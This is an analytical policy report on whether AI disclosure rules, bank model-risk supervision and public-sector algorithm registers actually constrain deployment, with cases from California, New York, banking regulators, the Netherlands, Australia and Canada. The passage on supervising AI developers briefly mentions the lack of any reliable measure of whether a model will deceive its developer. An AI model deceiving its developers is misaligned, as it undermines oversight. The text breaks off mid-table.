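Companies sometimes withhold models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations to use in finding and fixing flaws in important software.

A test result clearly affected deployment here, but probably not because of disclosure law. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to withhold the model from general release. SB 53 would have allowed a general release if the company's own framework did. Fear of being blamed for a wave of hacking would explain the decision without any disclosure law. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 over fears of misuse in 2019, when no such law existed.

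OpenAI's handling of Astra is a better candidate for a case where disclosure changed what a developer did. The company paused some internal work on the model after it reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, which SB 53 obliges the company to follow.

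Even so, OpenAI had adopted that framework voluntarily years before the law. It was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and the attorney general opened his investigation the same month. A maximum fine of $1 million would have worried it less than either of these. SB 53 may have contributed to the pause, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

### Hiring software in New York City

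New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a disclosure law for users of AI. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law doesn't stop employers from using a tool with a lower ratio.

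For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for compliance. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for applicants.

Although those numbers look terrible, the other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that their tool was exempt, since the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a lawbreaker from an employer with nothing to disclose. Nearly all the audits they did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have found a reason not to post them.

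The city made little effort to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% didn't reach the right place.

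Applicants rejected by a tool are badly placed to complain, because they may not know it exists. The frontier laws avoid part of this problem, since the large developers are few and well known. But the laws' incident rules give developers much the same discretion as New York employers have. The developer is the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident, and if it decides the event doesn't count, the state may hear about it only if someone else finds out and reports it.

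### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation. They are writing about mortgage papers, medical consent forms and the terms people accept when they install software.

They too describe a chain, in which lawmakers must choose the right information to require, companies must supply it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each step is difficult, and people have good reason to skip the reading because they face far more disclosures than they have time for. Simplifying a form doesn't help much because the decision itself is still complicated. Lawmakers keep passing such rules because they cost the government little, offend few people and look like action, but they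 can take the place of rules that would work.

California's experience fits that last point. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a kill switch, neither of which SB 53 required. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But Wiener is not a neutral source, and after the veto the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all.

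Supporters of AI disclosure can reply that Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly criticize disclosure to ordinary people, and few people expect a ChatGPT user to read a safety framework. Reports to expert bodies don't depend on busy or confused readers. METR, for example, read Anthropic's reports closely enough to find weaknesses in them.

This reply is convincing about reading but not about acting.

 

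METR can publish criticism but can't order changes, and California's Office of Emergency Services can receive reports from developers and the public but can't stop a model. Arnold and Llerena want such agencies to have investigative powers and the authority to update reporting rules as risks change. They also want the information to reach officials who can use it. An expert body with those powers would avoid most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism, but it would resemble a supervisor much more than a recipient of disclosures.

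### Records that would show an effect

Comparing the number of delayed releases before and after a law takes effect provides only weak evidence of its impact, because there are so few delays. Suppose ten developers each plan three major releases a year and normally delay 10% of them for safety reasons, or three in total. Doubling that to six would be a large effect, but six or more delays would happen by chance in about 7% of years even if the law changed nothing. New York's and Illinois's later start dates don't provide a clean comparison either, because the same companies release the same models in every state.

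Records of individual decisions would be more useful. Developers could give a regulator a confidential log for each major model, showing the planned release date, the safety results, any later change of plan and the reasons staff gave at the time. If managers repeatedly delayed models because they would otherwise have had to publish a bad result, that would be good evidence that disclosure changes what developers do. The log should also cover internal use. It should include changes to the framework too, because a company that loosens a rule shortly after a model fails the matching test has responded to disclosure in the wrong way.

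Incident reporting is easier to check. Journalists, victims and security researchers sometimes find incidents on their own, as Reuters did with the German website. If they found 20 in a year that met the legal definition, and developers had reported only five of those to the state, the estimated reporting rate would be a quarter. This estimate would be rough because outsiders mostly find incidents that affect people outside the developer. Separately counting incidents that fell just short of the definition would show how many go unreported even when everyone obeys the law.

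## Evidence from banking

Large banks already keep the kind of decision record that AI developers don't yet have to give a regulator. For each important model, the bank records who tested it, what they found and who allowed it into use. Government examiners can read these files in confidence and make the bank fix a serious problem. Banking is therefore a useful test of whether checking systems and stopping them works. It is an imperfect guide to the newest AI, though, because in April 2026 American regulators left such AI out of their main guidance on models.

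### Getting a credit-scoring model into use

Banks call this practice model risk management, and it is easiest to follow through one model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, built a simple one from real applications for credit lines secured on homes. It takes five facts about an applicant, x₁ to x₅, and calculates a risk score p between 0 and 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅

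The weights, β, come from the records of past borrowers. The model approves applicants who score below 0.45, denies those who score 0.55 or more, and refers anyone in between for review.

Han built the model for an experiment. A large American bank that wanted to use it would normally follow the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The bank would start by adding the model to its inventory, a list of every model in use or under development. The entry would include enough detail for the bank to understand the model's risks. The bank would also decide how much scrutiny the model needs, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. A model used to decide thousands of loans would get much more scrutiny than one used to forecast how many customers will visit a branch.

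The next step is validation. Reviewers check whether the design makes sense, whether the people in the data resemble those who will apply, and how the model's predictions compare with what happened. Han kept back 1,937 applications to test the predictions, and the model scored 0.79 on a standard measure called AUC. If you picked at random one borrower who fell behind and one who didn't, the model would give the first a higher risk score 79% of the time. Validation generally happens before a model's first use, so it is the step most likely to delay that use. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use the model earlier, with limits or closer monitoring.

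Approval depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which requires the model's critics to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation limits deployment when a faulty model cannot launch until the fault is fixed. If the lending department can ignore a critical report and launch anyway, validation is only internal disclosure.

After launch, the bank monitors the results. Suppose the model predicts that 80 of 1,000 approved borrowers will fall behind, and 110 do. If borrowers fall behind independently, chance would usually move the total by about 9 either way (√(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92)), so an excess of 30 is a strong sign that something is wrong. A recession might have hit many borrowers at once, or the model might no longer suit the people applying. The bank could then adjust the score, rebuild the model or stop using it.

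Many banks buy models from suppliers that may refuse to share their code, data or method. The guidance still recommends validating these models, which gives banks a reason to press suppliers for information. A member of the public reading a safety report can't do this.

Validation can stop a model, but banks rarely publish how many models their validators reject or send back, so outsiders can't measure how often it stops an unsafe one.

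### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and it was the main American guidance on model risk management for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced it with SR 26-2. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

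| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No size threshold | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Validation | More weight on reviewers' organisational independence | More weight on the quality of the review |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Ignoring the guidance | No promise that examiners won't criticise | Examiners won't criticise a bank for this alone |

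Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions, such as moving money through a bank's software. The agencies excluded both from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers Han's five-variable formula but not a language-model agent that approves the same loans. In principle, a bank could avoid the guidance by replacing a simple model with one that is much harder to check.

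The exclusion gives banks less freedom than it appears to. One footnote tells banks to work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits, and another says regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with these risks. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor welcomes the exclusion because it removes uncertainty and makes it easier for banks to innovate. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out how to handle agents themselves.

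The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including AI agents. Examiners received help with their questions before there were rules for banks.

### Examiners' new questions about AI

In September the umbrella group for state banking regulators published a playbook for inspecting AI, with questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so the playbook could reach many small banks that SR 26-2 mostly leaves out. Eight days later, American Banker reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to AI agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

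The OCC issued an AI framework on 4 November. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order, but it covers ordinary banking uses such as lending decisions, payments and fraud detection. It lists sixteen areas for examiners to consider, including privacy and cybersecurity, and gives an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

The OCC's tiers depend mainly on what could go wrong. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors such as whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers and how much the system can do alone. The list does not include training compute. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A compute threshold would probably treat the sophisticated model as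 riskier.

Higher-risk systems may need closer human control. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. If a lending agent handles 2,000 applications a day and a loan officer needs five minutes to check each one, the bank needs about 21 officers working eight-hour days. With fewer, either applications wait or officers stop checking them properly. One officer could watch the same agent from a dashboard, but might notice a bad decision only after a customer has received it.

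Most of this is guidance, and the federal documents disclaim any new requirements.

| Text | Legal force | What it could do to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Guidance | Encourage a bank to validate a traditional model before use |
| State playbook | Guidance for examiners | Prompt questions and requests for documents |
| OCC framework | Guidance for examiners | Prompt closer examination of high-risk uses |
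| Law against unsafe or unsound banking | Enforceable | Support an order to change or stop a practice |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Enforceable | Penalise discrimination or a failure to give reasons for a denial |

The OCC says it doesn't expect banks to use its framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But banks typically follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. A bank has to deal with the same regulator on many other matters, and it knows what the examiner will ask. The examiner's questions therefore have a force that a public report on an AI model usually lacks, even though they are non-binding.

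*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing six people familiar with the matter, that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. American regulators have been asking banks which advanced models they use and what limits they place on them. Nobody has yet published evidence that these questions stopped a deployment.

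### What financial firms say limits them

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed firms about their use of AI and published the results in November 2024. Just under 120 firms answered, including banks, insurers and asset managers. Three-quarters already used AI, and another 10% planned to within three years.

Firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint. The next largest were the rules on resilience, cybersecurity and outside suppliers, and the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. Among non-regulatory constraints, firms ranked model safety, security and robustness first and a shortage of skilled people second. Compute was not among the leading constraints.

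That makes sense because outside suppliers provided about a third of the AI uses in the survey, so finding enough chips was often the supplier's responsibility. A small scoring model like Han's would run on an ordinary laptop. A severe compute shortage could still raise prices for banks, particularly now that agents can work for hours on one task, but there is no sign in the survey that this had happened by 2024.

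Firms also kept people involved. About 55% of AI uses had some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The fully autonomous share may have risen since then as agents improved.

The survey is better evidence of what burdens firms than of what keeps unsafe systems out. Most respondents had already found ways to use AI, so, like Rodrik's camels, they are the ones that could cope with the constraints. A privacy rule may also block a harmless fraud detector while allowing a bad lending model that uses data lawfully. Still, the answers point towards rules on use and doubts about the models themselves, and a bank's validators and examiners have some influence over both.

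### Reasons for the customer, files for the examiner

An American lender that rejects an applicant must generally send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the decision or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

With a formula like Han's, a lender can find the reasons for a decision by comparing the applicant with a typical borrower. Each fact raises the applicant's score by β(x − x̄), where β is the fact's weight, x is the applicant's value and x̄ is the typical value, before the score is converted to a probability. The largest contributions become the reasons. Han checked the stated reasons for one denial by changing three factors, one at a time. Each change lowered the score below 0.55 and turned the denial into a referral, so the reasons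 described what the model did. A language model can write a more fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

The notice lets a customer correct a mistake or dispute a decision. It also mildly restricts which models lenders can use, because a lender that can't work out the reasons for a model's output can't lawfully complete the notice.

European law goes further, because it can stop a company from using a system in a particular way as well as make the company explain itself. The EU's data protection law generally forbids purely automated decisions with serious effects on people, unless the person consents or another exception applies. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

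The second case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information confidentially to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

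SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria, which consumers can calculate themselves. It had promised more transparency before the ruling, so the ruling explains only part of the change. Even so, the new score is a clearer change to a working system than any that California's frontier law has produced. It is weaker evidence of whether lending decisions became safer or fairer.

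Examiners can catch failures that customer notices don't reveal. In one of Han's tests, a small language model approved all 32 credit applications, including 12 that the older scoring model had denied. No applicant would have received a rejection notice or had reason to complain. An examiner or validator reviewing all 32 decisions together would have spotted the problem at once.

The best evidence on examiners concerns banks' overall risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning lower profits. This is good evidence that confidential supervision can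 change a company's behavior, though the study wasn't about AI.

Results also depend on the examiner. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient, banks failed more often. Good procedures may therefore achieve little if the examiner is reluctant to use them.

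### When a bank can't reconstruct a decision

Examining an old decision requires some record of how the system made it. Han argues that agents often leave too little evidence and calls the shortfall the "verifiability gap":

gap = max(0, evidence needed − evidence kept)

The more authority an AI agent has, the more evidence a bank needs about its decisions. If the agent only summarises a loan application, a loan officer can explain the decision. But if the agent itself denies the loan, the bank may have to show months later why the agent did so and whether the same process would give the same answer.

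Han's account is mainly theoretical. Han doesn't calculate the gap for any real bank decision, and the predictions about how banks will behave are untested. One prediction is that banks will give agents less authority than the technology would allow, because they can't keep enough evidence to defend giving them more. If that is right, record-keeping could become a binding constraint on deployment.

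Han does present data on how the evidence is lost. In the clearest result, retraining the credit-scoring model on more data, without changing its design or the score cut-offs, left overall accuracy almost identical but changed 23 of the 1,937 decisions. One applicant's score fell from 0.558 to 0.549, which turned a denial into a referral. An auditor who had only the new model couldn't reproduce or properly explain the original denial.

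A bank can simply keep the old version of a model it owns, but this is harder when the model comes from an outside supplier. Han gave the same 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but each of the later two differed from the first on three cases. A supplier can also withdraw settings that customers need to repeat a test, as Anthropic did with the setting that controls randomness. Changing how agents work together had a larger effect than changing releases. A single agent and a team of ten, built on the same small model, disagreed on half of the 32 cases, although each gave consistent answers when Han repeated the test.

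These samples are too small to show how often real banks would have these problems, and most of the tests on teams of agents used small models. A changed answer may also be an improvement. But the results show that approving an agent once isn't enough, because the approved system can change even if the bank does nothing. Han recommends a new approval whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the available evidence changes significantly. If a supplier won't let the bank preserve what it needs, the bank can give the agent less authority or run a model on its own machines.

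Many lenders may depend on the same supplier. Han examined 24.4 million mortgage applications from six large states between 2019 and 2023. Each year, two systems owned by the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac handled between 78% and 90% of automated decisions. An error in one system could affect thousands of lenders, but fixing it could also help them all. These figures measure market concentration and are not evidence that any lender lost the ability to explain a decision.

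### Supervising AI developers like banks

Some people want AI companies to be examined the way governments examine banks. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post hostile to the idea, quotes an opinion article that calls bank supervision "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". The post objects that this would create yet another bureaucracy of experts.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that periodic inspections and standard reports aren't enough in a complex, fast-moving industry. It proposes giving regulators broad access so they can follow each company continuously and learn how it works. Such a regulator could ask why a company changed its safety framework a week before a release, without waiting for an annual audit. A regulator that could also order changes would have the power that METR lacked when it found weaknesses in Anthropic's reports.

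Supervisors need a lot of discretion to do this. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would therefore allow supervision only where it can achieve a goal that no other kind of regulation can, and where that goal matters enough to justify the risk of giving officials so much discretion. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills presents supervision as the approach that might best reduce risks while still allowing innovation.

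Koonin objects that AI companies, unlike banks, could escape supervision by moving abroad or publishing their models. A bank needs a charter to operate, deposit insurance to reassure its customers, and access to the central bank, none of which an AI company needs. Because supervisors can threaten to take these away from a bank, even their private criticism gets attention, and they rarely have to make the threat.

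This objection is right about current law, but legislators created much of the banks' dependence. They could also require AI companies to accept supervision before selling frontier models in the United States, much as the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A company that left would then give up its American customers. Publishing a model in protest would also be expensive, since the company would be giving away what it sells.

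A government could make access to large computing clusters conditional on cooperation with examiners. This could give examiners more of the leverage that bank supervisors get from control over central-bank access. Like other compute controls, it would do little about small or downloaded models.

Banks' purchasing decisions offer a narrower way to limit unsafe deployment. If examiners pressed banks to validate the AI they buy, a developer that refused to share evidence could lose those customers. SR 26-2 weakens that pressure by excluding generative AI. Pressure from banks also wouldn't cover internal deployment at the developer, or uses outside finance.

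AI supervisors would also lack some of the measures that bank examiners rely on. Banks report their capital, loan losses and cash, and low capital, high losses and a shortage of cash are all recognised dangers. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether a model will deceive its developer. Examiners of AI companies would therefore have to rely more on judgement, which the companies could dispute more easily.

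A rival proposal is modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June Google proposed a similar body for AI, and in July its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, called for one by the end of the year, according to Lawfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. An industry-funded body could pay for scarce experts more easily than a government office. It would still need legal power, since FINRA's power depends on brokers generally having to join before they can deal with the public.

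### The dispute over examiners' criticism

Supervisors with strong leverage don't always use it. Silicon Valley Bank had a charter, deposit insurance and access to the Federal Reserve when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and that supervisors had not done enough to make it fix the problems they had identified. Tarullo (2026) describes how fears of contagion then led the government to take extraordinary measures over one weekend.

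Regulators have since made formal criticism harder. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed reserving it mainly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and for actual violations of banking law. Supporters argue that examiners waste time on paperwork and miss the risks that sink banks. They see the long list of findings at Silicon Valley Bank as a sign that examiners had poor priorities. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wants lighter treatment for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

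The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap policies that limit bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Opponents of these limits can also cite Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners found many of the problems but didn't press the bank hard enough to fix them.

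Under the proposed test, whether an examiner could formally criticize a bank over an AI system would depend largely on whom the system hurts. A hacked payments agent could cost a bank enough to meet the test. A lending agent that wrongly rejected a few hundred applicants would barely affect a large bank's finances, so an examiner might be unable to formally criticize the bank without also finding that it had broken the law.

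## Evidence from public administration

Someone wrongly refused a bank loan can try another bank, but someone whom the state wrongly accuses of benefit fraud has nowhere else to apply and often can't afford a lawyer. Government agencies have used automated systems on people in this position for more than a decade. Some of these systems did serious harm, and later inquiries established who knew about the faults and why nobody stopped the systems sooner.

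### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show them why it had flagged a family. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

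If officials found a missing signature, or parents had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total about €1.2 billion.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. That August the national ombudsman publicly criticised the treatment of the same group, more than 200 families who had used one childminding agency. Neither warning ended the recoveries. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story from 2018, while two members of parliament pressed ministers for documents. The highest administrative court had upheld full repayment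 for years and changed its position only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Human investigators had picked out those 200 families, and officials and judges read the law in a way that made small mistakes ruinous. A fairer model would have put fewer innocent families through that process, but the process would still have been brutal.

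A second Dutch system, SyRI, combined records from many government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The state had refused to reveal the risk model, partly because it feared that fraudsters would learn to evade it, so the court couldn't check how the system worked. The court counted that secrecy against the state and didn't require the claimants to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

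### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, with no machine learning. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depend on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records usually gave an annual figure, which the system spread evenly over the year.

Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half, she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her income over the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system uses this average to calculate that she was overpaid by A$450 each fortnight. It bills her A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

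Staff had previously treated about 20,000 such mismatches a year as leads to investigate. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It later agreed to refund the money, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves while facing debt demands.

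Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. By January 2017 newspapers were explaining the flaw. In March a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that an average didn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite his ruling.

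Challenges in the Federal Court finally forced the government to act. When one woman challenged her debt, the department recalculated it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. In a second case, which Victoria Legal Aid ran for Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. It had stopped relying on averages alone about a week earlier.

The public therefore knew how Robodebt worked almost three years before it ended. A description of the method, which most algorithm registers contain, would have added little. The legal advice and Carney's rulings would have been far more useful to people fighting their debts.

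### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, that would avoid these failures. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the attempt. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them nationality, gender or age. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, consulted outside experts and published information about the project.

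The first version of the model still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Leaving out nationality doesn't prevent this, because other facts about an applicant can indicate it. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, which seemed to solve the problem. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped the model that November, after spending about €500,000.

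The city stopped Smart Check because it had tested the model on live cases before relying on it, and the politicians in charge accepted the bad result. Openness alone had not been enough, since the city had carried on after a council representing welfare claimants objected to the whole idea. Returning to caseworkers did not guarantee fairness, because they may be biased too. But the pilot exposed only about 1,600 applicants to a faulty system, whereas Robodebt billed 433,000 people.

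### Far below any compute threshold

None of these systems came near a compute threshold. Averaging the income of 433,000 people takes perhaps 100 million simple operations. A laptop that performs 10¹¹ operations per second completes 3.6 × 10¹⁴ in an hour, which should be more than enough to train a model like Smart Check. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 28 billion times larger.

These cases show that a FLOP limit can't be a government's only protection against harmful automation. A cap on the Dutch tax office's compute would have prevented the harm only if it were low enough to stop the office from running its payroll too. Supporters of compute controls never claimed that a FLOP limit would prevent harm of this kind.

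### How much the registers cover

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, a public list of the automated systems that government bodies use. Most entries were voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, many of them still experiments. Only 5% of these systems, about 22, were in the register.

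Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) gives public bodies a template for explaining how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government made it compulsory across central government in 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (UK government, 2024) sets out which tools need a record and how to handle sensitive information. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports 59 published records in May 2025, 53 from the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site.

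The same post reports that departments met a promise to publish records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. That promise left out the many public bodies attached to departments, and it relied on departments to identify their own tools. There is no reliable total of systems in use to compare with the 125. In 2024 the audit office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* found that 37% of the public bodies answering its survey had deployed AI and another 37% were piloting or planning it. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that departments were deploying "a growing number" of AI tools (*Government Departments*, Murray, 2026), so a record of the tools they had in March 2025 will quickly go out of date.

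The American inventories are much larger. Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They had deployed or were piloting about half of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive puts the one-year increase at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they use different counts for 2024.

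Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that it had begun listing research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The inventory also excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose systems could do some of the worst damage.

| Scheme | Published records | What they can be compared with |
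|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithm register, 2024 | About 22 of the AI systems the auditors counted | 433 systems in use or under trial |
| British ATRS, April 2026 | 125 | No reliable total |
| American inventories for 2025 | 3,611 | Covers most civilian agencies, by their own count |

Even complete disclosure may not tell people much. Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative a year later.

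There is very little evidence that a register entry by itself has led an agency to withdraw a system. Britain's Government Digital Service says in *Working in the open* that it evaluated the ATRS in March 2026, but it examined whether the records increased public understanding and trust, which they could do without changing the tools they describe. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know that a system affects them, which was also true of the job applicants in New York.

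### Canada's conditions on use

Canada and the United States go further and attach conditions to the use of a system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and departments had to start complying in April 2020. Before a system goes live, the department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about what the system decides, whom it affects and whether mistakes can be reversed. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels.

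Requirements become stricter at higher levels. From level II, experts who didn't build the system must review it. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. Departments must also publish the completed assessment.

If a department's planned safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the risk score. A system that scores 80% of the maximum risk starts at level IV, but the deduction takes it down to level III, so it no longer needs ministers' approval. A department can therefore lower its own score by planning good safeguards or by answering optimistically about them.

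In 2024, researchers at Western University listed 303 automated tools that the Canadian government had used or tried. Departments had published only 18 assessments by then, though many of the 303 tools didn't make or support decisions about people and so probably didn't need an assessment. There is no public count of systems that departments abandoned or never proposed because of the assessment.

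### The American deadline

The United States sets a blunter condition in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and requires them to "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't comply. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained staff and a way for people to appeal. The Biden administration had set a similar rule for December 2024, as Just Security notes.

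A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Some categories, such as medical diagnosis and hiring, count as high-impact unless an official documents why a particular use doesn't qualify.

| | Canada's directive | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
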